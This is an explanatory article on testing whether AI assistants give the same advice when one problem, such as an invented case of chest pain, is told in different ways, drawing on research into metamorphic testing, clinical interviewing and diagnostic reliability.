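# Measuring whether AI assistants give consistent advice when the same problem is told differently

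## What does it mean for advice to be consistent?

People ask AI assistants (chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) what to do about symptoms, quarrels, legal trouble and pay. One person lists the facts neatly, another begins with the story of a bad week, and a third writes in dialect or leaves the important thing until last. Consistency testing means giving an assistant the same problem in several such forms and comparing the advice it gives. The method comes from software testing and is related to older research on how doctors and other interviewers get people to describe their histories.

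### One case, three tellings

Take an invented case, purely as an illustration. A man of 58 has had chest tightness on the stairs for two days. This morning it came on at rest, lasted ten minutes and brought sweating with it. His father had a heart attack at 55. These facts form the fact sheet, the list that every version of the case must carry and that the tester fixes before writing any of them. A nurse might pass them on like this:

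> Male, 58. Two days of chest tightness on climbing stairs. One ten-minute episode at rest this morning, with sweating. Father had a heart attack at 55.

The man himself, worried about his job, might write:

> I don't know what to do. I've missed two shifts this week and my manager says one more and we need to have a talk, and my wife's hours got cut in March so it's all on me. I'm 58, I can't just walk into another job. My dad had his heart attack at 55 and I keep thinking about that. I missed the shifts because the stairs make my chest go tight, two days now, and this morning it did it for ten minutes when I was only sitting there, and I was sweating.

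Or he might play it down:

> This is a quick one, and it's probably nothing. My chest has been tight going up the stairs the last two days. I had it sitting down this morning as well, for ten minutes, and I was sweating. I'm 58, so things creak. Dad had a heart attack at 55, but I'm not my dad. Is it worth bothering anyone?

Each of these is a telling, meaning one way of presenting a problem, including its wording, voice, dialect, order and surrounding story. All three should get the same answer. NICE's *Recent-onset chest pain of suspected cardiac origin* (2010), a guideline for clinicians in England, lists chest pain with marked sweating among the possible signs of an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. A patient with these symptoms should go to hospital as an emergency if he is in pain now, or if he had pain in the last 12 hours and has no normal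 heart tracing, as is the case for anyone typing at home.

A retelling can easily change the facts by accident. A writer aiming for a casual tone would naturally replace "marked" sweating with "a bit sweaty", which changes the severity as well as the style. Emphasis matters too. The NHS's *Chest pain* page advises the public to call 999 for chest pain with sweating, and to see a GP about chest pain that "comes and goes". This man's pain comes and goes, so an assistant that gives most weight to the stairs and little to the sweating could easily advise seeing a GP.

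### Substance apart from tone

Substantive advice is what the person should do according to the answer, how urgently, and on what conditions, leaving aside tone and wording. For the chest-pain case a ladder of four steps captures most of it:

1. emergency care now
2. a doctor within two days
3. a routine appointment
4. care at home

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool using nearly the same scale, with "the next few weeks" as its third level.

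Suppose one reply reads "Call 999. Do not drive yourself." A second sympathises with the man about his missed shifts, says his worry is understandable, and then asks him to ring 999 straight away and unlock the front door. These two replies sound nothing alike but advise the same level of urgency. A third repeats the second almost word for word, but ends by suggesting that he ring his GP and ask to be seen tomorrow. A measure of text similarity would pair the second reply with the third, even though the difference between them could affect whether he survives.

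Conditional advice is harder to place on a ranked scale. In the ChatGPT Health test, some replies to a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, advised seeking care "within 24–48 hours" but added, "Seek emergency care sooner if you develop persistent vomiting." The condition improves the advice, but the timeframe is still wrong. A score based on the scale reflects only the timeframe, so a careful test also records the conditions.

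### Four properties that come apart

"Reliable" can mean at least four things, and an assistant can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What the tester varies | Good result in the chest-pain case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Nothing: the tester compares the answer with a reference, such as a guideline | Emergency care now |
| Consistency across tellings | The telling, with the facts held fixed | The same rung for all three tellings |
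| Repeatability | Nothing: the tester sends the identical telling again | The same rung each time |
| Responsiveness | One decisive fact, with the style of the telling held fixed | A lower rung once the episode at rest is gone |

An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the advice unchanged, as when a tester sends all three messages about the man's chest. Its basic result is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the advice category differs between two tellings. Language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same message in two ways, so the flip rate has to be compared with the noise floor, which is how often the advice category differs when the identical telling is sent twice. If the nurse's summary and the playing-down message get different advice categories in 12 cases out of 100, and the summary sent twice does so in 10, the change in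 telling probably had very little effect, though confirming that requires statistical analysis.

The noise floor depends on the task. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put the same clinical decisions to 12 models ten times each. For 11 of the 12, all ten answers agreed in at least half the cases; for six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, they agreed in at least three quarters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, much less consistent on longer jobs such as handling airline bookings. Models that could do a task often failed to do it every time. A single yes-or-no decision probably gives runs fewer chances to differ than a job with dozens of steps.

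Terms in this field can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues use "consistency" to mean what the table above lists as repeatability, and their "prompt robustness" is close to consistency across tellings. They compute prompt robustness as accuracy on reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This formula can miss changes in advice. If a rewording turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, a flip rate counts all ten changes, but accuracy stays the same and prompt robustness is a perfect 1.

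In practice, too, a model can be consistent and still often wrong. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked five small models 600 exam-style medical questions, each worded in five ways. Gemma 2 was the most consistent. On average, 84 to 89% of its answers to a question agreed with its most common one, depending on the question set. It was also the least accurate, at 33 to 44%, and on 77 of 200 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings. Llama 3.2 was less consistent but more accurate. These models have only two to seven billion parameters, so the percentages will not carry over to the much larger assistants most people use, but those assistants could also have a low flip rate and be wrong every time.

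### Why an invariance test needs a changed fact

An assistant that answered every health question with "see a doctor within two days" would be perfectly consistent but useless. Its flip rate and noise floor would both be zero. Its accuracy would not look terrible either, because that advice was correct for ten of the 30 vignettes in the ChatGPT Health test that had a single correct answer.

The real tool, running on a version of GPT-5 mini in January 2026, showed some of the same tendency towards middle levels of urgency. Its answers were too urgent in 64.8% of responses to patients who could have stayed at home, and not urgent enough in 51.6% of responses to emergencies. The emergency figure comes from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and the ketoacidosis case. The testers separately analysed four textbook emergencies, including stroke, and the tool never underestimated the urgency of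 those.

The remedy is a changed-fact control, a version in which the tester changes one decisive fact so that the advice should change too. For the man with chest tightness, the tester removes this morning's episode at rest and leaves the tightness that comes on the stairs and goes when he stops. The physicians behind the ChatGPT Health test placed new exertional chest pain at "within 24–48 hours", so the advice should drop one rung. Each telling needs its own control, which makes six messages, three with the episode at rest and three without it. A good assistant gives one answer to the first three and a different answer to the other three. If it gives different advice for the two nurse's summaries but the same advice for the two messages that play the symptoms down, it has missed the decisive fact in the casual telling, which the invariance test alone might not have revealed.

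The chest-pain case starts at the most urgent level of advice, so its control can only call for something less urgent, and an assistant that sends everyone to hospital will fail it. A case that starts at "care at home" needs a control that calls for more urgent care.

Models seem to be worse at dropping a warning than at adding one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on drug-safety rules that apply only to certain patients. One rule calls for a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol in older adults whose kidney function is below 30, but the question describes a man whose kidney function is 52, so the rule does not apply. Average accuracy was 63.6% on fixed cases and 45.1% on cases where a changed patient fact decided whether the rule applied. Models got 57.7% right when the change made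 a warning necessary and 37.1% when it made one unnecessary. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered both halves of a pair correctly 48.3% of the time. When models wrongly kept a warning, their explanations mentioned the changed fact in 85.6% of cases, so they had usually identified the fact but not applied it.

Some of that gap may come from the format. Once a warning no longer applies, the right option is often "None of the above", which language models have trouble with for reasons unrelated to patients. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, cite earlier work in which accuracy on licensing-exam questions fell substantially when such an option replaced the correct answer. A ladder of advice avoids this problem because every rung is an instruction to do something.

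A model that passes one invariance test and a changed-fact control may still be inconsistent in other ways. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the records of intensive-care patients and asked for the risk that each would soon need a ventilator. Adding neutral information left the estimates unchanged. Worse breathing measurements raised them at least 97% of the time, and better ones lowered them in 87 to 92% of cases. But when the patient's data stayed fixed and only the earlier risk estimate supplied with it changed, from 10% to 90%, the new estimate moved by 26 percentage points. In a long chat, an assistant's first estimate becomes part of its later input, and an invariance test built from single messages would not detect this influence.

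In *CLIR-Bench* (2026), which poses multiple-choice questions about patients' measurements over time, other models often gave the same answer after researchers edited the evidence that should decide it, but also changed their answers after irrelevant edits. On the irrelevant edits, several models scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Similarly, *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) describes image models that still give confident yes-or-no answers after a tester swaps the patient's scan for an unrelated one. Asking these models the same question again reproduces the error.

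### Metamorphic testing and CheckList

The idea of testing a program by comparing two of its outputs predates chatbots. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for software whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, confirming that no shorter path exists is impractical. But if the links run both ways, swapping the start and end should not change the shortest distance. If the program returns two different distances, it has a fault, even though the tester may not know which answer is wrong. The path itself may differ as long as its length does not, just as two replies to the man with chest tightness may differ in everything except the rung. Matching distances don't prove the program is correct, since it can make the same mistake in both directions. Software researchers still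 use the technique, and *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to software libraries.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language software with a toolkit called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a harmless change, such as replacing the place name in a tweet sent to an airline, and check that the program's reading of the tweet's mood stays the same. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect, such as adding "You are lame." to the tweet, which should not make the mood more positive. Changed-fact controls are directional tests. Google's commercial service at the time failed 20.8% of the place-name tests and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase.

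Neither kind of test needs a correct answer for each tweet. This is a large advantage for testing advice on family quarrels or pay, because a tester can check whether two tellings get the same treatment even where there may be no guideline to consult. However, someone must be sure that the change between tellings shouldn't affect the answer. This is clear when Cuba becomes Canada in a tweet. A full retelling of a man's morning could much more easily change a fact by accident, so retellings need their own rules.

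### Fairness, and the limits of one wording

The man who plays down his symptoms has the same heart problem as the man in the nurse's summary. If he gets worse advice, he is penalized for being embarrassed, tired, or unused to describing his body to strangers. Medicine already has a norm against some of this, as NICE instructs clinicians not to assess the symptoms of an acute coronary syndrome differently in men and women, or in different ethnic groups. Language models do not reliably meet a comparable standard for how patients describe their symptoms. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical models lose accuracy when patients speak for themselves.

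An ordinary accuracy score can miss such differences. Half of the vignettes in the ChatGPT Health test were borderline, meaning that either of two adjacent levels of urgency was acceptable. The tool scored 99.5% on those between "emergency" and "within 24–48 hours". Yet across all the borderline cases, adding a statement that minimised the symptoms raised the share of answers that shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%. *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a news summary for clinicians from Epocrates, reports that the shift was towards less urgent care. Either level was defensible for any one patient, but it is harder to defend recommending the less urgent one more often when someone plays down the symptoms.

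Scores from a single wording can also mislead people choosing between models. Gourabathina and colleagues compared five models with physicians on whether a patient should manage at home, see someone in person, or have a test or referral. On the original texts, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the researchers rewrote the patients' messages in more colourful language, GPT-4o's agreement fell by ten points. MedGemma-27B had the lowest score on the original texts, but its agreement fell by no more than four points under any rewrite.

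A rewrite might have changed the case itself, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only cases where the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same. In those cases, averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13, while the physicians gained 0.8. This is stronger evidence that the effect is real, though it is fairly modest for GPT-4o. All five models are now old, but Rabanser and colleagues, who tested models released as late as mid-2026, still found that robustness to rewording varied substantially between models, with generally modest gains in the latest ones. Their tasks were web research and customer service, so the result is only indirect evidence about advice.

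## What do intake interviewers know about how people tell their problems?

Doctors and lawyers usually hear a problem as a story and ask questions to get the facts they need. Oyedokun, Adeloye and Balogun (2016), in *Clinical history-taking and physical examination in medical practice in Africa*, cite studies from the United States, India and Brazil in which history-taking accounted for 76 to 79% of diagnoses. An AI assistant that answers a first message without asking questions has only the story. Research on interviewing shows what people tend to leave out of these stories and why two professionals can disagree after hearing the same one.

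### From a story to a list of facts

A well-run medical interview moves from open questions to closed ones. With the man of 58 whose chest has been tight, it might go like this:

1. The doctor asks a question that names no topic, such as "What can I do for you today?"
2. The man talks, and the doctor adds only "uh-huh" or "What else?" until he has finished.
3. The questions narrow, from "Tell me more about the tightness" to "When does it come on?"
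4. The doctor asks about symptoms the man has not mentioned, such as breathlessness or pain in the arm, and notes each "no".
5. The doctor reads the list back, and the man corrects it.

Deciding when a patient has finished an opening statement requires a rule. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda*, counted the statement as complete if the patient said so ("That's it"), asked a question about the problem ("Is my chest pain serious?") or answered no to "Anything else?"

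Noting a "no" matters because a patient who never mentions breathlessness may not have it, or may not have thought it worth mentioning. Once he has denied it, its absence can go on the fact sheet like any other fact.

Reading the list of concerns back lets the doctor and patient agree on what the visit will cover. In a teaching example from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the doctor keeps asking "What else?" until the patient thinks she has covered everything. The doctor then reads back a cold with some chest pain, a sore shoulder and her blood pressure, and suggests leaving the shoulder for another day. Without the repeated question, she might not have mentioned the chest pain until she was getting ready to leave.

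Openings are messier in real consultations. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, reports that doctors tend to ask "How can I help?" about a new problem and "How are you doing?" at a return visit. Patients do not always notice the difference. In a visit transcribed in *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits*, the doctor asked "What can I do for you today?" and the patient answered, "I'm not doing no good." She then mentioned a fever, a cough and a sore throat. When the doctor tried to list these, she started talking about a prescription and whether it was linked to her restless legs.

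Narrowing questions also have a drawback. *What to take up from the patient's talk?*, a study of psychiatric intake interviews, found that clinicians often asked a routine question instead of responding to what the patient had just disclosed, and that these questions usually moved the talk from the patient's experience to medical facts. The doctor gets a cleaner list but may never learn that the man is afraid of losing his job, and that fear could determine whether he goes to hospital.

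Law schools teach a similar order for a first meeting with a client. The client says what is wrong and what they hope for, tells the events from the beginning, and only then answers questions aimed at a particular claim or defence. The story and the list can differ even more than in medicine. Someone who has lost a job may talk mainly about how the manager behaved, even if their claim depends on the date of a letter.

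### How soon doctors interrupt

Doctors often interrupt patients before they finish describing their problems. In the best-known study, from 1984, Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel analysed 74 visits to an inner-city practice, 60 of them with trainees. On average, the doctor redirected the patient after 18 seconds, most often after the first concern. One of the 52 redirected patients went back and completed their list of concerns.

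Marvel and colleagues repeated the analysis on 264 visits to 29 experienced family physicians in the United States and Canada. The average time before the doctor cut in rose to 23.1 seconds, and patients finished their opening statement in 28% of visits, up from 23% in the earlier study. The doctors most often cut in with a closed question.

At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, 23 seconds is about 58 words. In the worried version of the chest-pain message, which starts with the missed shifts, the word "chest" first appears at word 71. A doctor who interrupted at the average time would have heard about the manager, the wife's hours and the father's heart attack, but nothing about the man's own symptoms.

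Later figures look worse, though they are harder to interpret. In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues studied 112 recorded visits, nearly half with specialists. Clinicians drew out the patient's concerns in 36% of visits. In those visits, they interrupted 27 of 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds. Uninterrupted patients took a median of six seconds to state their concerns. In a letter to the journal, Mohammed and Yeung (2019) objected that at least half the patients should therefore have finished stating their concerns before the doctor interrupted.

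That does not follow, because the two medians describe different patients. Those who finished in six seconds probably had little to say, and Singh Ospina and colleagues suggest that many of them were reporting no concerns. But the objection does expose a weakness in the data, since nobody knows how long the interrupted patients would have gone on.

The 12-second figure from *Speaking and Interruptions During Primary Care Office Visits* (Rhoades, McFarland and colleagues, 2001) has a similar problem. In three quarters of the 60 follow-up visits the study covered, the patient finished the first statement without interruption. A Swiss study of 335 patients and 14 doctors provides better evidence on how long people need. It timed how long patients talked when nobody stopped them, and most finished within two minutes, according to HealthDay's *Give Me Two Minutes, Doc*.

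Doctors can have good reasons for interrupting. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, which describes a form patients fill in before seeing a GP, notes that patients often repeat history the doctor already has. An AI assistant usually has no such record at the start of a chat, but it does receive the whole message, even if the user mentions the main problem late.

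### What stays unsaid

Even without interruptions, people leave things out or bring them up late. In Marvel and colleagues' recordings, patients raised a new concern after the history-taking in 20% of visits. The rate was 34.9% when the doctor had never asked an open question about concerns and 14.9% when the doctor had.

Letting patients finish seemed to matter less than asking for their concerns at all. Late concerns came up in 15.8% of visits where patients completed their opening statement and 22.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. *Evidence to support listening*, a digest for GP training, says Beckman and Frankel found significantly fewer late concerns when patients finished, so the two studies disagree. Both were observational, and a patient with one simple problem is more likely to finish and less likely to have anything to add.

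*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007) gives firmer evidence from an experiment. 224 patients listed their concerns before seeing one of 20 family physicians, so the researchers could check which concerns never came up, much as a tester checks a telling against a fact sheet. After four ordinary visits, each physician followed the patient's main complaint with one of two randomly assigned questions. Asking "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, while the same question with "anything" instead of "something" had no clear effect. Neither question made visits longer.

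In the 1980s, the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman devised the cognitive interview to help police draw out witnesses' memories. It asks witnesses to picture the scene again, report everything however trivial, go through the events in a different order, and describe them from another person's position. In experiments, people who have watched a filmed or staged crime give considerably more correct details this way than in an ordinary police interview, along with a few more wrong ones. Open questions bring longer answers, most of them accurate. Closed questions fill particular gaps but also encourage guessing, and a question that assumes an answer can lead people to adopt it.

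A message typed to an assistant is more like an answer to an open question with no follow-up. The details it includes are probably fairly accurate, but the writer stops wherever they think the story ends.

### Why two clinicians disagree

In the 1970s Robert Spitzer, Jean Endicott and Eli Robins, who were developing research criteria for psychiatric diagnosis, sorted the reasons why two clinicians give the same patient different diagnoses. Later researchers adapted the scheme. The version in *Use of a structured functional evaluation process for independent medical evaluations*, a plan for studying how psychiatrists judge fitness for work, has four kinds of variance between experts and adds change in the patient. Applied to the man with chest tightness, it looks like this:

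| Source of disagreement | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information variance | The facts each clinician obtains | One asks about pain at rest and the other does not |
| Observation variance | What each picks up or remembers from the same facts | Both hear about the sweating, but one forgets it |
| Interpretation variance | How much importance each gives to the same facts | One takes the sweating as a warning sign, the other as nerves |
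| Criterion variance | The rule each applies | Both suspect the heart, but only one sends people to hospital once the pain has stopped |
| Real change | The patient's condition | The tightness has gone by the second interview |

Each cause needs a different remedy. A fixed set of questions reduces information variance, and written diagnostic criteria reduce criterion variance. Having several experts rate the same recording rules out real change in the patient as a source of disagreement, since they all see the patient at the same moment.

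### What structured interviews did to reliability

If most patients in a clinic are depressed, two clinicians who guess "depression" every time will agree often. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

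Structured interviews, in which the clinician works through set questions, spread after a 1970s project compared British and American psychiatrists and found that the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia far more often. According to *The psychiatric interview*, a standard interview and shared criteria greatly reduced the difference. The project introduced both together, so the result cannot show how much each contributed.

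The gains did not last for every diagnosis. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, compare kappas for schizophrenia across several decades. Kappa was 0.57 in a 1974 review, 0.81 in the field trials for DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual published in 1980, and 0.46 in the trials for DSM-5, published in 2013. Standards also fell, since researchers in the 1970s called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, while the DSM-5 researchers described 0.40 to 0.59 as "good".

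Studies differ in how well clinicians agree partly because of what the second clinician hears. Both clinicians hear the same answers in a joint interview, but in a test-retest design the patient is interviewed again from the beginning, so the second interview may draw out different information (information variance) or the patient's condition may have changed. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* summarises results for the SCID-5, a widely used structured interview based on DSM-5. Agreement was high in joint interviews and only slightly lower on retest, with kappas of at least 0.75 for mood and psychotic disorders.

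*Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)*, a study of 245 patients in Tehran, found a much larger drop on retest. For depressive disorders, the coefficient was 0.95 between two interviewers but 0.40 on retest. For schizophrenia and related disorders, it fell from 0.99 to 0.51. It fell least for obsessive-compulsive disorder, from 0.95 to 0.77. The size of the drop evidently depends a good deal on the diagnosis and the setting.

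*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* attributed 73.2% of mismatched diagnoses under DSM-5, and 92.2% under ICD-11 (the World Health Organization's classification), to information variance, meaning differences in the information interviewers obtained. Because the interview was structured, these differences came mostly from the women's answers. Women described their symptoms differently from one occasion to the next, and some of the symptoms may really have come and gone.

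### What a finished text leaves to test

Written cases remove the interview, so every doctor assigned a case receives the same information. Boberg and colleagues gave 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries two cases each from a set of nine, translated where necessary, and asked them to choose from 30 diagnoses. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Chance agreement was 13.1%, so Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle many raters, was 0.48. Years of experience made no significant difference.

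Doctors disagreed much more about some cases than others. For one case written to depict schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia, whereas 94% recognised the bipolar case. Boberg and colleagues think that doctors often focused on a conspicuous feature, such as obsessions, and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms that should have decided the diagnosis. The 55% depends heavily on the choice of cases, because four of the nine depicted schizophrenia or a related disorder, and these were by far the hardest. The researchers also did not tell doctors to apply the diagnostic criteria systematically, so some of the disagreement may be criterion variance.

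An AI model that receives a finished text is in the same position as these doctors. It cannot obtain different facts by asking different questions, so information variance is zero as long as every telling contains the whole fact sheet. If the advice still changes by more than the noise floor, the test is measuring interpretation in the broad sense: which facts the model picked up, how much weight it gave each one, or where it drew the line between two levels of urgency. The same logic lets researchers study doctors' judgement by changing only the order of the facts in a written case or adding a suggestion.

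A finished text cannot show whether the assistant would have asked about pain at rest if the man had left it out. Measuring that requires a conversation, preferably with members of the public. An assistant can therefore have a low flip rate on complete messages and still give poor advice to people who leave out important details.

A professional's notes are also an unreliable source for the neutral version. *Resemblance of Symptoms for Major Depression Assessed at Interview* compared structured interviews with the hospital records of 1,970 Chinese women with recurrent depression. The two sources agreed closely on age of onset (correlation 0.93) but poorly on individual symptoms (average kappa 0.32). A tester who compared a chart note with the patient's own words could easily be comparing two different sets of facts.

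A story can keep its emotional effect when it is written down. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the recording and finish with the suspect's statement, while 16 would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Some of those who put off the recording worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. But research they cite found that people judge sad children the most credible, and that the effect is just as strong in transcripts as in recordings. Written tellings can therefore carry at least some of the influences a tester wants to study.

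### Actors who tell one case the same way

Medical educators have long needed to present the same patient to many doctors, so they use standardised patients, actors who learn a case and present it the same way each time. The alternatives are chart review and direct observation, but *Assessing Clinical Judgment* (1985) explains that a patient's chart may not reflect what happened in the room, and that a doctor who knows someone is watching may behave differently.

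The actor learns more than a list of symptoms. A role card for the man with chest tightness, invented here, might read:

- Opening line, word for word: "My chest has been tight going up the stairs."
- Volunteers if the doctor lets him go on: it began two days ago, and his father had a heart attack at 55.
- Says only if asked: it came on at rest this morning, lasted ten minutes and made him sweat.
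- Denies if asked: fainting, pain in the arm.
- Manner: embarrassed, jokes about his age.

To create a second telling, the trainer changes the opening line and the manner but not the facts. A written message has no counterpart to the facts a person "says only if asked", so a tester has to include those facts, and any denials that matter, in every version.

To check fidelity, trainers record performances and compare them with the card line by line, marking each fact as correct, missing, given too early or invented. A second rater scores some of the recordings independently to check that the marking is reliable. When several actors share a role, trainers compare their performances. They also repeat the checks over time because actors start to improvise. If the actor visits a clinic unannounced, researchers ask the doctor afterwards whether anything revealed that the patient was an actor.

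The same line-by-line check works for written tellings, which at least do not drift from one use to the next.

Simulated patients also let researchers deliberately change one thing about a consultation. In *Investigating the impact of extraneous distractions on consultations in general practice*, six GPs each saw six simulated patients for up to 15 minutes. The researchers interrupted three of each GP's consultations with, for example, a phone call to the patient or a query from a receptionist. They assigned the interruptions to consultations at random so that the harder cases would not systematically be the interrupted ones. A GP who saw the same case twice would probably recognise it, but a tester can send a model every telling of every case, each in a fresh chat with memory switched off, and compare the answers case by case.

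## When do two tellings describe the same problem?

A change in advice counts against an assistant only if both tellings describe the same problem. The worried man's message also mentions a manager and his wife's working hours and conveys a mood, and a sensible adviser might take some of that into account.

### Three classes of change

Testers can sort the differences between two tellings by whether they bear on the advice. In the chest-pain case, the classes look like this:

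| Class | Examples | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries no evidence | "chset" for "chest"; a remark that it has rained all week | No |
| May carry evidence | "It's probably nothing"; "my wife thinks it's nothing"; a delay in seeking help | Disputed |
| Alters a fact | His age left out; "I took some bicarb and it settled" | Possibly |

Similar edits can fall into different classes. A typo in "chest" is harmless, but one that turns 58 into 85 alters a fact. A mention of rain is irrelevant, but "it's been freezing" could be evidence, because cold air is a well-known trigger of angina, the chest pain that comes from narrowed heart arteries. A delay usually belongs in the middle class, but one that moves the last episode to the day before yesterday alters a fact, because NICE's advice depends on whether the pain came within the last 12 hours.

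Researchers also define sameness differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tests 23 models, is stricter and requires both versions to be true in exactly the same circumstances. The three chest-pain messages are equivalent under the first definition but not the second, because only one of them mentions a manager. The first definition suits retellings better, but applying it requires someone to know the correct answer, which may be impossible for a family quarrel.

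### Can the way of telling be evidence?

There is a good argument that mentioning the wife's opinion can change the problem. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that he thought speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. The teaching handout *Grice's System* lists another of his maxims, "Be relevant", under "Relation". If the man mentions that his wife thinks it is nothing, listeners will assume he has a reason. Perhaps he did not look ill when she saw him this morning.

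Psychologists make a similar argument about framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, "85% of patients survive five years" and "15% die within five years" are logically equivalent. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) argues that reacting differently to such statements is irrational only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. A doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the treatment is worth having.

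A second reason is that people often have no settled ranking of two options, so choosing differently under two descriptions need not be an error (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025, *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*). The same could be true of advice about a quarrel between sisters, where phoning now and waiting a week may be equally sensible.

These arguments are weaker for the man's chest pain. His hedging may mean that the pain was mild, but it may also come from embarrassment, fear of losing a shift or a lifelong habit of not making a fuss. Someone who knows him might be able to tell which, but an assistant reading one message from a stranger usually cannot. The message also states the important facts directly, so the hedging adds less information.

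Bayes' rule shows how much a hedge could matter:

odds after the hedge = odds before × (share of people with the condition who hedge / share of people without it who hedge)

Both shares must refer to people who report the same facts. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of men with this history have an acute coronary syndrome, and that 20% of those men write "it's probably nothing", compared with 30% of the others. The hedge then lowers the odds of the syndrome from 0.25 to 0.17, and the probability from 20% to about 14%. The hedge is real evidence, but a 14% chance still calls for emergency care. Evidence this weak should change the advice only in cases that were already close to the line between two rungs.

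Testers should therefore report results for the middle class separately. Before testing the assistant, they can also ask doctors what they would advise, showing each doctor only one telling of a case. If the doctors' advice stays the same across tellings, testers can reasonably expect the assistant's to stay the same too. Gourabathina and colleagues used physicians' advice in a similar way. The check is imperfect because doctors may share the bias that testers are looking for.

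### Building and checking the tellings

The fact sheet comes first. It should give exact values and specify which facts and denials each message must state outright. A clinician should approve a list of story details the writer may add.

Once the tellings exist, someone who has not seen the writing instructions checks each one against the sheet. A checker who knows that a message should sound dismissive may be too generous and let a softened symptom pass. Here is the check for the three invented messages about the man's chest:

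| Item | Nurse's summary | Worried message | Message playing it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Stated | Suggested only by "my wife" | Missing |
| Aged 58 | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Two days of tightness on the stairs | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Ten minutes at rest this morning, with sweating | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Father's heart attack at 55 | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Additions | None | Missed two shifts because of the tightness; trouble at work; money worries | "Probably nothing"; "things creak" |

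The last message fails the check because it never gives the man's sex, although his sex does not affect the correct advice here. The worried message adds that the tightness has kept him off work, which could suggest a more serious problem. The tester should either include that detail in all three messages or remove it.

A retelling can keep every original fact and still add new ones, so additions need a separate check. *Same Illness, Different Voice* retold 1,000 exam cases, and an automated auditor confirmed that all 3,000 retellings contained every original fact. Three further checks, each by a different model, then looked for new material. Depending on the model, they found at least one clinically relevant addition in 79 to 94% of the retellings in patients' voices, compared with 23 to 61% of those in a clinical voice.

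The reviewers' work is also worth checking. Three physicians reviewed 300 of those retellings and flagged no missing or altered facts. That could mean the retellings were faithful or the physicians were skimming, and one of them did give every retelling the top score for realism. Romanou and colleagues guarded against skimming by including deliberately poor paraphrases, which made up about 5% of the sample their annotators rated. A tester could do the same with messages that leave out a known fact.

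The last step is to ask people whether the messages sound real. Clinicians have heard many patients describe their symptoms, but they cannot judge whether a message sounds like someone from a community they don't know, and machine-written dialect is especially hard to check.

### Where facts leak

Some errors are common enough to check for specifically. Mistakes with negation are one example, because a single word can reverse a fact. "No pain in my arm" might become "my arm's not too bad", which suggests some pain.

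Figures of speech can add symptoms. "I was sweating about the rota" means the speaker was worried, but in this case a reader could take it for a warning sign. "I broke out in a cold sweat when my manager rang" is worse, because it also gives the sweating another cause.

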